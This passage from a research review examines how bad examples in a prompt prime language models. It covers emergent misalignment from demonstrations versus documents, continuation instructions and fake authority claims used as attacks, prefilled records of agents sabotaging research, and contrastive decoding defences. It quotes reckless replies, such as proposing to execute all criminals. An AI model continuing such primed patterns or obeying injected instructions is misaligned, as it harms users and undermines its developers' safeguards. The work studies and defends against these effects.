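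Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this question more formally. They let models generate further observations and add them to their own context. These observations contain no new information about the world, so a Bayesian model's predictions should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. The property held for short continuations but failed for longer ones.

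*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but argues that a model's predictions can still be close to Bayesian overall, even if the order of the examples affects them. The account may therefore be good enough to estimate how an average curve rises with more examples, but predict individual prompts poorly.

### The effect of a label

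On the Bayesian account, an unlabelled bad answer is evidence of a speaker who gives bad answers, but a credible label such as "wrong" makes it evidence of a speaker who recognises and rejects them. Adding more labelled bad examples should therefore make the model safer. For instance, if the label changed each example's likelihood ratio from 2 to ½, 14 examples would lower the odds of a badly behaved speaker from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 164 million.

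The experiments that produced these curves used unlabelled examples, so they don't test this prediction. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' experiment with harmful financial advice, where labelled examples produced no misaligned replies. The labels could have reversed the examples' effect or only cancelled it, and the result can't distinguish the two because a rate can't fall below zero. A better test would measure whether the rate of an already common behaviour, such as stock apologies, keeps falling as more labelled examples are added.

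Results with failed drafts are harder to reconcile with the prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that models usually did worse with a draft labelled as incorrect than with no draft. The account could still explain this if a failed draft is also evidence of a weak solver. But then the labelled wrong answers that improved results for Gao and Das should have done harm too, unless the right answer beside each one made the difference.

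### Copying as a separate process

The Bayesian account also leaves out copying, at least when its hypotheses are about kinds of speaker. In Gumaan's experiments, much of the effect of a failed tool call depended on its exact wording. If the failure had mainly been evidence of a careless speaker, a different failed call should have had a similar effect.

Dai and Patel separated copying from compliance by starting every demonstrated reply with "Answer:". Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals the same way, so it copied the form of the examples while rejecting the behaviour they demonstrated. A single measure of how badly behaved the speaker is can't explain this.

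By contrast, when the demonstrated replies began with an agreeable phrase, Gemma-4-31B began 52.1% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals with that phrase. Whatever made it refuse also stopped it from copying the phrase.

The account can explain copying if one of its hypotheses is that the speaker repeats earlier text. Such speakers are fairly common in ordinary documents, where names and phrases recur. But with enough hypotheses of this kind, the account could explain almost any result after the fact. To make it testable, researchers would have to specify the possible speakers and their prior odds before running the experiment.

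## Bad examples presented as behaviour to continue or as evidence

On the Bayesian account, a bad example is evidence about its speaker, so the same words are evidence about the assistant when they appear in a sample reply but about someone else when they appear in a quoted document. The best tests of this difference come from research on emergent misalignment.

Researchers first found emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated questions, in fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a small set of examples. Afonin and colleagues (2026) then showed that narrow bad examples in a prompt can cause it too. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, they explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructions that gave priority to the context made the effect stronger, as expected under this explanation.

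Liu and colleagues found the explanation too vague about what "context" means. Earlier prompts put the harmful answers in prompt-and-response pairs and ended with an empty space for the next response. These prompts therefore both showed the model harmful text and cued it to write more, and either could have caused the bad answers.

### The same advice in two formats

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful text fixed and changed how the prompt presented it. They drew ten sets of eight answers on each of two topics, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. One format showed each answer as a demonstration, after the user's question. The other gave the same answers, word for word and in the same order, as document excerpts to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions once with each set in each format, which gave 640 replies per topic and format.

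Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text didn't count. Garbled replies still stayed in the total. The demonstration-document gap is the misalignment rate with demonstrations minus the rate with documents:

| Topic | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap in points, before rounding the rates (95% interval) |
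|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

Demonstrations did more harm than documents in all twenty pairs of prompts, though the gap ranged from 11 to 44 points depending on the examples. When someone who felt isolated after moving abroad asked a question, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if it had seen the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few basic phrases if it had seen the documents.

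Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, where the model might just have stayed on the topic of the examples. But the recklessness also spread to the 35 questions with no such connection, where the rates with demonstrations were 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% with documents.

Liu and colleagues also tried 35 new questions and four prompt layouts, and found gaps of 51 to 68 points. The higher figures are unsurprising because the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out character traits. Documents produced no misaligned replies in seven of the eight combinations of topic and layout. The exception was sports advice laid out as a plain transcript, where 11.4% of replies were misaligned, perhaps because a transcript looks more like a conversation to continue.

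The subject of the bad examples also mattered. Demonstrations of false beliefs produced a 16.4-point gap, and bad medical advice led to misaligned replies only 4.7% of the time.

### Harmful content plus an invitation to continue

The demonstration and document prompts differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using a single set of financial advice. The question-and-answer layout wasn't enough to cause the effect, which almost disappeared when the same pairs were labelled as negative examples or presented as third-party reports. Removing the heading above the documents made no difference.

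Continuation framing, which means presenting text as behaviour to carry on, did matter. When the prompt instructed Gemini to continue the style of the documents, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction raised the rate for a log of the assistant's earlier responses from 3.9% to 52.3%. With this instruction, both rates were higher than the 37.5% for ordinary demonstrations, so putting harmful text in a document gives little protection if the prompt also instructs the model to imitate it.

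A crossed design then tested whether the instruction could do this alone. The documents contained either harmful or safe advice, and the prompt either did or didn't ask the model to continue in the same way. In the first version, the safe texts were only about half as long as the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote them to within two words of the same length and repeated the test on the 35 unrelated questions:

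| Documents | No instruction to continue | Instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful finance advice | 0% | 54.3% |
| Harmful sports advice | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice on either topic | 0% | 0% |

The joint effect is the change the instruction causes with harmful text minus the change it causes with safe text. For sports, this is (54.3 − 1.4) − (0 − 0) = 52.9 points. The increase in Gemini depended on both the harmful text and the instruction.

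A prompt that only described a misaligned character, without giving examples, still produced rates of 68.8% in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version.

Examples can prime bad behaviour even when each one is harmless on its own. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models accurate, harmless first-person answers about Hitler's life, such as being born in Austria near the German border. After about six of them, Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's details in half of its replies to questions about its own identity. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, and on a broader set of 38 questions from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its alignment fell much less.

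These facts contain no bad behaviour to copy, so the model must have inferred a character from them, which fits the Bayesian account. Checking each example for harmful content could therefore miss the problem. But up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names barely changed the model's character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples have this effect only if they point to a character who appears often in the training data.

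They also showed that a marker with no meaning of its own can control which examples the model follows. They mixed facts about Hitler, enclosed in start and end tags, with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama answered as Hitler when the new question had the tags, and answered more like the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

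This study is the closest independent support for the work on bad advice. It confirms, in other models and with other material, that a few examples can change behaviour on unrelated questions. But it didn't test examples presented as documents, so it doesn't show whether the gap between demonstrations and documents replicates.

### Who appears to have written the text

Chat software divides the context into messages with roles. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user and assistant messages contain the conversation, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. A message's role gives the model a clue about where the text came from.

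Liu and colleagues tested this clue by putting the same harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool. The user's last message then either asked a plain question or also told the model to continue the earlier pattern. The table shows the share of misaligned replies, out of 105 in each case:

| Model and topic | Assistant's turns, plain question | Assistant's turns, told to continue | Tool output, plain question | Tool output, told to continue |
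|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Bad examples attributed to the assistant had little effect without an instruction to continue the pattern. With that instruction, Gemini continued the pattern almost regardless of its source, while Grok continued it only when the assistant seemed to have written the examples. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok proposed immediately executing all of them if the examples were attributed to the assistant, but declined to continue the pattern if they were attributed to a tool. The difference in Grok is large, but it rests on three sets of examples per topic and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

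*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give extra weight to claims that arrive through a tool, so Grok's resistance doesn't mean that models generally discount tool output. A model can trust a tool's facts without imitating its tone. The same paper points out that a role is only a position in the text, so anyone who can write in that position gains the trust that goes with it. Reliably establishing where text came from requires a check outside the text, such as a cryptographic code on the tool's output.

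Writing "this comes from the developer" in a user message also has a different effect from using the real developer role. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared the two using conflicting instructions. When the developer's instruction came last, gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled text. But in tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed an instruction that came first less often in the real system message than as labelled text, possibly because the tool descriptions sit beside the instruction in a system message but before it when it is labelled text. The study didn't use bad examples, but its results are a reason to test a written label before relying on it in place of a role.

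An agent's unfinished task may itself lead a model to continue it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models 500 artificial records in which an AI agent was partway through serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research, and asked for the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, but Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, avoided it in only about 58%. Models that stopped seldom mentioned the earlier misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged it most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. Some of the newer models' improvement may come from recognising that the records weren't their own or that they were being tested, rather than from better behaviour.

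Other speakers' conduct can influence a model too. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games with other agents, especially malicious ones. This is a reason not to assume that third-party text is generally harmless. But the opponents' moves affected the agents directly, so the agents had reasons to react that a model reading someone else's financial advice doesn't have.

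### More examples with less effect

In Gemini, a few bad examples did more harm than many. Liu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and measured the share of coherent replies that were misaligned:

| Demonstrations | Finance | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

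For financial advice, the effect was strongest at two to eight examples and then faded as refusals became more common. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, harmful replies kept increasing over hundreds of demonstrations. A simple Bayesian curve can't explain the decline, since each further example should make the reckless speaker more likely. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice is easier for a model to recognise as an attack. But the test used only one collection of examples per topic, so the decline could also have been caused by the particular examples added at each step or by the length of the prompt.

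### A system message that marks text as evidence

If harmful text is dangerous because the model is invited to continue it, clearly stating that the text is only evidence might remove the danger. Liu and colleagues tested this against two kinds of user message. One directly told Gemini to follow the style of the harmful text, and the other added a fake claim of authority. They tested each message without a system message and with one that marked the text as untrusted evidence.

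| User message | Finance, no system message | Sports, no system message | Either topic, with system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to continue | 53.3% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Fake claim of authority | 40.0% | 56.2% | 0% |

Zero in 105 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, but the drop is still very large. The model still read the marked text. In a separate test, it had to find a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted part of the prompt, and it succeeded in all 64 attempts in every condition with such a system message.

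The system message both described the text as evidence and had higher priority than the user's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these worked. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the defence. System messages didn't help in the study of competitive games, where repeating the system prompt often made the antisocial drift worse.

The shop's bot is more likely to encounter bad text in documents it looks up. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues built a collection in which half the documents contained harmful advice, and used software to retrieve eight for each question. When the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. With an instruction to follow the documents' behaviour, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions all matched the documents' topic. On the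 64 general questions, Gemini gave misaligned replies in only 2.7% of cases with the finance documents and the same instruction, and the difference from neutral framing wasn't significant after correction.

### Which models are susceptible

The large gaps come from one model. In the same kind of test, other models showed a smaller gap or none:

| Model | Gap for finance | Gap for false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
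| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 points | 6.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last three models gave only 32 replies per condition. Zero in 32 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%, so the test could easily have missed an effect as weak as Kimi's. Seven open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap either, even when some received 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent.

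These tests used demonstrations without an explicit instruction to continue them, and such an instruction has a stronger effect. GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned replies in 20.3% of cases with the instruction and in none with neutral framing. A model that resists one kind of example may not resist another. The Hitler facts changed the behaviour of Qwen3-Next 80B, although Liu and colleagues found almost no effect in the Qwen models they tested.

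### How far to trust the misalignment scores

A model judged the replies, so Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 of them without knowing which prompt had produced each one. By their labels, the rates of misaligned replies after demonstrations were 31.3% for finance and 26.3% for sports, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The judge flagged 85% of the replies that people considered misaligned, and people agreed with 93% of its flags.

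The judge did worse on the later experiments. In a sample of 80 replies that deliberately included difficult cases, it flagged 14 as misaligned. A human rater agreed with all 14 and found another 20, all from prompts that invited the model to continue bad behaviour. The misalignment rates reported for the experiments on roles and system messages are therefore probably too low, though the contrasts between conditions hold.

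Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* why small rates of emergent misalignment deserve suspicion. They rescored the same replies from fine-tuned models and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and style, after which 5.88% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. An effect the size of Kimi's could come from such details. A difference between 30% and less than 1% under the same judge is much harder to explain this way, and Liu and colleagues found the same ordering with other thresholds and with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

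Gupta and colleagues also criticise studies in this field, including the one by Afonin and colleagues, for using about 50 questions or fewer. The main experiment here used 64, not many more, so the repeat with new questions is valuable. A single overall rate also doesn't show what kind of misconduct occurred. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in fine-tuned models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

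### Ordinary instruction following

A sceptic could argue that Gemini followed the demonstrations as an implicit instruction to answer in the same way, and that nothing has gone wrong with its values. This explanation predicts the results of the crossed design, because a model following that instruction would answer recklessly after reckless text and safely after safe text. Liu and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with it.

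Their attempt to find a more specific mechanism was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished the combination of harmful text and an invitation to continue. But strengthening this direction didn't make the model more misaligned, and weakening it had no clearer effect than changing unrelated directions.

Research on role-play gives the sceptic some indirect support. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used linear probes to measure whether a model represents a statement as true or false. They gave models the personas of historical figures, such as Darwin, through prompts, in-context examples or fine-tuning. The models spoke in character, but their internal representation of what was true changed little.

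Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect than fine-tuning on a historical persona. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, it raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods that the figure would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the misaligned model stood by false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the persona model.

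A model given bad advice in its prompt may therefore be closer to playing a role than a model fine-tuned on such advice. However, Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test such prompts, and they acknowledge that their probes may measure how likely or coherent a statement seems rather than whether the model treats it as true.

Instruction following also doesn't explain why some models generalise so widely from a few bad answers and others don't. Eight pieces of reckless financial advice could be read as an instruction to give more of the same or to be reckless about everything, and Gemini often acted on the broader reading. The same examples had no measurable effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which can also follow instructions.

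## Contrastive decoding: subtracting what a bad prompt makes likely

In the prompts discussed so far, the bad material sits in the same context the model replies from. Contrastive decoding puts it in a separate one. For each token, the software runs the model once with a good prompt and once with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. It then favours tokens that are more likely under the good prompt than under the bad one.

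The second run shows what to avoid, so priming is useful here. The more strongly the bad prompt primes the behaviour, the more clearly the run shows what to avoid. The shop's bad prompt, for instance, could ask for a reply full of stock phrases.

### The subtraction rule

A common form of the rule gives each token this score:

score = (1 + a) × log p(good) − a × log p(bad)

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the token's probabilities under the two prompts, and a sets the strength of the subtraction. The software then converts the scores back into probabilities. With a = 1, a token's final probability is proportional to p(good)² / p(bad).

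Suppose the shop's bot is about to write the first word of a reply and has three options:

| First word | Good prompt | Bad prompt | p(good)² / p(bad) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3125 | 16% |
| "Sorry" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 80% |
| "Thanks" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% |

"Unfortunately" was the most likely word under the good prompt, but the bad prompt made it even more likely, so its probability drops to 16%. Both prompts gave "Thanks" the same probability, but it also loses half of that because "Sorry" gains so much.

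The rule has a serious weakness with rare tokens. A nonsense token might have a probability of 0.001 under the good prompt and 0.0000001 under the bad one. Its value in the fourth column would be 0.001² / 0.0000001 = 10, over six times that of "Sorry", and the bot would write it about 83% of the time. Both prompts make the token very unlikely, but the rule gives it a high value because it is 10,000 times less likely under the bad prompt.

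A plausibility constraint prevents this. Before subtracting, the software discards every token whose probability under the good prompt is less than a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off in this example is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The nonsense token is discarded, and the other three words keep the final probabilities in the table.

### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, developed an early version that needs only a description of the unwanted trait. They put a line such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the text the model was continuing, and checked which next words this made more likely. They multiplied each such word's ordinary probability, p(good), by e^(λ × (p(good) − p(bad))), where p(bad) is its probability with the line added and λ sets the strength. Other words' probabilities changed only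 in the final rescaling that makes the total 1.

With λ = 10, this would leave "Unfortunately" with about 5%, "Sorry" with 76% and "Thanks" with 19%. "Sorry" would still be four times as likely as "Thanks", as it was under the good prompt. The subtraction rule makes it sixteen times as likely, so self-debiasing interferes less than subtraction with words that the bad prompt doesn't favour.

Schick and colleagues tested it on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,225 text openings that models tend to continue in toxic ways. They targeted six traits at once, including threats and profanity. They also measured how poorly the model predicts ordinary writing, using its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

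| Strength (λ) | Continuations with an unwanted trait, average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

An automatic classifier produced these rates. When people judged continuations of 100 openings, they found the traits about half as often as the classifier did, but their rate still fell from 25.2% to 12.7% at the highest strength. They also rated the altered text as slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

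Schick and colleagues argue that self-debiasing works better than the simpler method of writing "The following text is not racist" before the text, partly because language models at the time handled negation badly. That line would also make the model more likely to write about race, since people rarely say that a text isn't racist unless it has something to do with race. A sentence about sunshine would become an unlikely continuation. Self-debiasing computes the ordinary probabilities without adding a line about the trait.

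This is a good explanation of how a prohibition could prime what it forbids in a model that only continues text, but it's less convincing for models trained to follow instructions. In the Taboo experiments, for example, a plain prohibition removed most of the forbidden words.

The method also depends on the model's ability to recognise the trait. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text showed one of the six traits, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time.

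### Subtracting a model trained on bad text

A bad distribution can also come from a model trained on bad text. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained an "anti-expert" model on about 160,000 toxic online comments. In one version of their method, they subtracted it from GPT-2 Large with the rule above, at a = 2.

In the full version, they also trained an expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments from the same collection. They then added twice the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to GPT-2's own. The results for 10,000 harmless text openings were:

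| Version | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity of the output | Diversity of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The anti-expert greatly reduced toxicity even without a matching expert, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive. This is probably because toxic online comments differ from GPT-2's usual text in length, topics and style as well as toxicity, and the subtraction penalises all of these differences. The expert shares the features unrelated to toxicity, so in the full version those features mostly cancel out.

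This kind of anti-expert doesn't need much data. With about 650 toxic comments, the full method reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method in the study.

### Weak models and neutral prompts

Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the plausibility constraint in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), while working on a different problem. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so their method subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from those of a large model in the same family. Human raters preferred the resulting text for its coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard form of random sampling.

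Their score, log p(large) − log p(small), depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so nonsense is especially likely to get the highest score. In one passage where "1961" was a correct next word, the large model assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Because "NetMessage" was about 37,500 times as likely in the large model, it scored much higher than "1961".

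The score also works badly when both models are right. After "unic", both gave a probability of about 99% to "orn", which completes "unicorn". The difference was close to zero, so worse continuations scored higher.

The constraint solves both problems. Li, Holtzman and colleagues kept only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top choice under the large model. This excludes "NetMessage" and leaves only "orn" after "unic".

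Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the subtraction rule to two prompts for the same model, a method they took from image generation. In a test with the chatbot GPT4All, they subtracted its default prompt, which asks for "an appropriate response". The good prompt was otherwise identical but asked for something like "a sad response".

They compared replies with and without subtraction for 1,740 combinations of instructions and user questions. At a = 2, people preferred the reply with subtraction 75% of the time when asked which followed the instruction better, and they judged the two about equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance started to fall with stronger subtraction. The study collected 611 votes across six strengths, so the 75% probably rests on only about 100 of them.

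The default prompt is neutral, not bad. The experiment therefore shows that subtraction can make a model follow a good instruction more closely, but not that this requires a bad prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) later added the plausibility constraint to the same method.

### PromptCD

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, combine these ideas in a method that works with any behaviour a user can describe in a pair of prompts. To make a model rely on a supplied text, for example, the positive prompt tells it to answer faithfully from the text, and the negative prompt tells it to answer from its own knowledge. The method has five steps:

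1. The software makes two versions of the input, one with the positive prompt and one with the negative prompt.
2. The model computes the probabilities of the next token for each version.
3. The software applies the plausibility constraint, using the probabilities under the positive prompt.
4. It scores each remaining token as log p(positive) − 0.5 × log p(negative) and converts the scores into probabilities.
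5. It chooses a token, adds it to both versions, and returns to step 2.

The last step keeps the two versions comparable. If each continued with its own reply, the replies would soon be about different things, and the difference between the versions would mean little.

The score in step 4 is exactly half the score from the earlier rule with a = 1, so it ranks tokens in the same order but spreads the probability more evenly when the software samples at random. The three words in the shop's example would have probabilities of about 26%, 59% and 15%.

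Bi and colleagues designed the method for cases where a good prompt helps, but not enough. In one test, a question depended on a false statement in the supplied text that the official language of France was English. The positive prompt raised Llama-2-7B's logit for "English" from 12.21 to 17.06, but "French" was still higher, at 17.58. Subtraction would reverse the order if the negative prompt made "French" at least 2.8 times as likely as "English".

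Bi and colleagues tested PromptCD on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they gave the models texts that contradicted the models' knowledge and counted how often the models answered from memory. For comparison, they used two existing prompts that encourage models to rely on the text. In a second test, they counted how often the models replied safely to adversarial prompts.

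| Model | Answers from memory, ordinary prompt | Better of two special prompts | PromptCD | Safe replies, ordinary prompt | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.8% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 40.6% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1% | 21.0% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 95.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6% | 17.0% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

PromptCD suppressed answers from memory better than either special prompt in all four models, but it didn't always produce more answers that matched the text. Compared with the better special prompt, those answers rose by 13 points in Mistral, 8 in Qwen and only 1 in Llama-2, and fell by 2 in Llama-3.

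The safety results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Bi and colleagues compared PromptCD with the unaltered models and with two methods that change a model's weights, but not with the positive prompt alone. A good safety instruction might have produced much of the improvement without any subtraction.

PromptCD needs the plausibility constraint. To check for gibberish, Bi and colleagues measured the percentage of replies that contained either the answer from the text or the one from memory. For Llama-2-7B, this was 78.9% with ordinary decoding, 77.8% with PromptCD, and 30.7% with PromptCD without the constraint. The other three models also did much worse without it.

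### The cost of a second run

Running the model twice takes longer. PromptCD took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding. Self-debiasing needs another run for every additional trait, so a long list requires much more computation. Li, Holtzman and colleagues limited the extra computation by using a second model with about 1% of the large model's parameters.

The extra computation could instead be used to run a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared subtraction with ordinary decoding from a model twice the size on nine standard tasks. They found no significant difference on five tasks, while subtraction did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two. These tasks measured general ability, so the results don't show which option is better for removing a particular fault.

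The software also needs the token probabilities, though partial access can be enough. Liu, Sap and colleagues applied DExperts to a GPT-3 model using only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the chance of toxic text fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. Subtraction only makes an unwanted phrase less likely, whereas banning the exact string at the decoder rules it out.

### Choosing the bad prompt

The two prompts should differ only in the unwanted trait, since the rule penalises every difference between them. If the shop's good prompt asks for a warm reply with a delivery date, and its bad prompt only asks for stock phrases, subtraction also changes how often the bot mentions dates. A better pair would have the same instructions and customer message, and differ only in one sentence about stock phrases.

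Even a closely matched pair of prompts can target the wrong behaviour. Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. For sexual orientation, the bad prompt introduced text that "discriminates against people because of their sexual orientation". One pair consisted of the claims that gay men can't be trusted and that straight men can't be trusted. Both sentences fit the bad prompt, so the method couldn't separate them, and bias in this category rose slightly in all three models.

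The bad prompt must also produce the bad behaviour. A model with strong safety training may refuse a request for harmful advice, and subtracting the bad prompt's predictions would then make refusals less likely in the real output. The models that are hardest to prime may therefore be the least suitable for this method, and a developer should read some replies to the bad prompt before using it.

### Whether the subtraction causes the improvement

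The strongest criticism of contrastive decoding comes from research on models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't there. To reduce such errors, developers run the model a second time in a way they expect to produce more of them, for example by adding noise to the image or a misleading instruction to the prompt, and subtract the result from the original run.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction itself helps. They used three models to describe 500 images, and counted the descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object:

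| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Subtracting a run with a noisy image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Subtracting a run with only the least useful parts of the image | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Plausibility constraint without subtraction | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

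Greedy decoding did best in every model, and the constraint alone usually did better than the full methods. The constraint discards unlikely tokens, which brings random sampling closer to greedy decoding. When contrastive decoding does better than unconstrained sampling, the improvement may therefore come from the constraint rather than the subtraction.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction in LLaVA with random adjustments of similar size. This gave an error rate of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for the noisy-image method. They suggest that the subtraction fails because the second run still contains most of the information about which objects are present. A misleading instruction, for example, does not change the image. The subtraction cancels this shared information, and the remaining difference has little to do with the errors.

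Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *CONCOR* that the constraint inflates scores. They also found that some methods score higher on yes-or-no questions partly because they make the model say "yes" more often. But when they removed these influences, some methods still corrected errors. They tested this by giving models 2,000 images, each with five objects to choose from, and measuring how the subtraction changed the scores of the right and wrong objects before any filtering.

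The method with a misleading instruction is the closest to a bad prompt, and its effect depended on the model:

| Model | Accuracy without subtraction | Accuracy with subtraction | Questions where subtraction favoured the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.1% | 77.5% | 93.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 21.8% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

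A stronger subtraction amplifies whatever effect the second run has. When Chen and colleagues raised a from 1 to 3 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy with the misleading instruction rose further, to 83.2%. Accuracy with the noisy image had already dropped to 69.2%, and it fell further, to 63.3%.

These results apply only partly to text. A noisy image leads a model to invent objects indirectly, whereas a prompt for threatening text asks for the unwanted trait itself. The early text experiments also avoided the problem with the constraint. Schick and colleagues used no such constraint, and their search method was the same with and without self-debiasing. Liu, Sap and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its most likely tokens in both conditions. Their full method also kept the output about as diverse as before, so a shift towards greedy decoding is unlikely to explain the drop in toxicity.

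PromptCD is more open to the criticism because it combines a positive prompt, a constraint and a subtraction. The constraint can't change greedy output by itself, since the most likely token always passes, but it does change sampled output. To find out what the subtraction adds, the shop should compare the full method with the good prompt alone, using the same constraint and sampling settings. A further test that replaces the bad prompt with a neutral one would show whether the bad prompt matters.

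### Negative prompts in image generation

Many people already use this kind of subtraction when they generate images. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. Users can give it a negative prompt, such as "glasses" or "blurry". At each step, the model estimates the noise once for each prompt, and the software combines the estimates:

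estimate = (1 + w) × estimate(positive) − w × estimate(negative)

This is the subtraction rule with noise estimates in place of log-probabilities. The model processes the word "glasses" in a negative prompt as it would a request for glasses, and the software subtracts the resulting noise estimate, so the model doesn't have to interpret the word as a prohibition.

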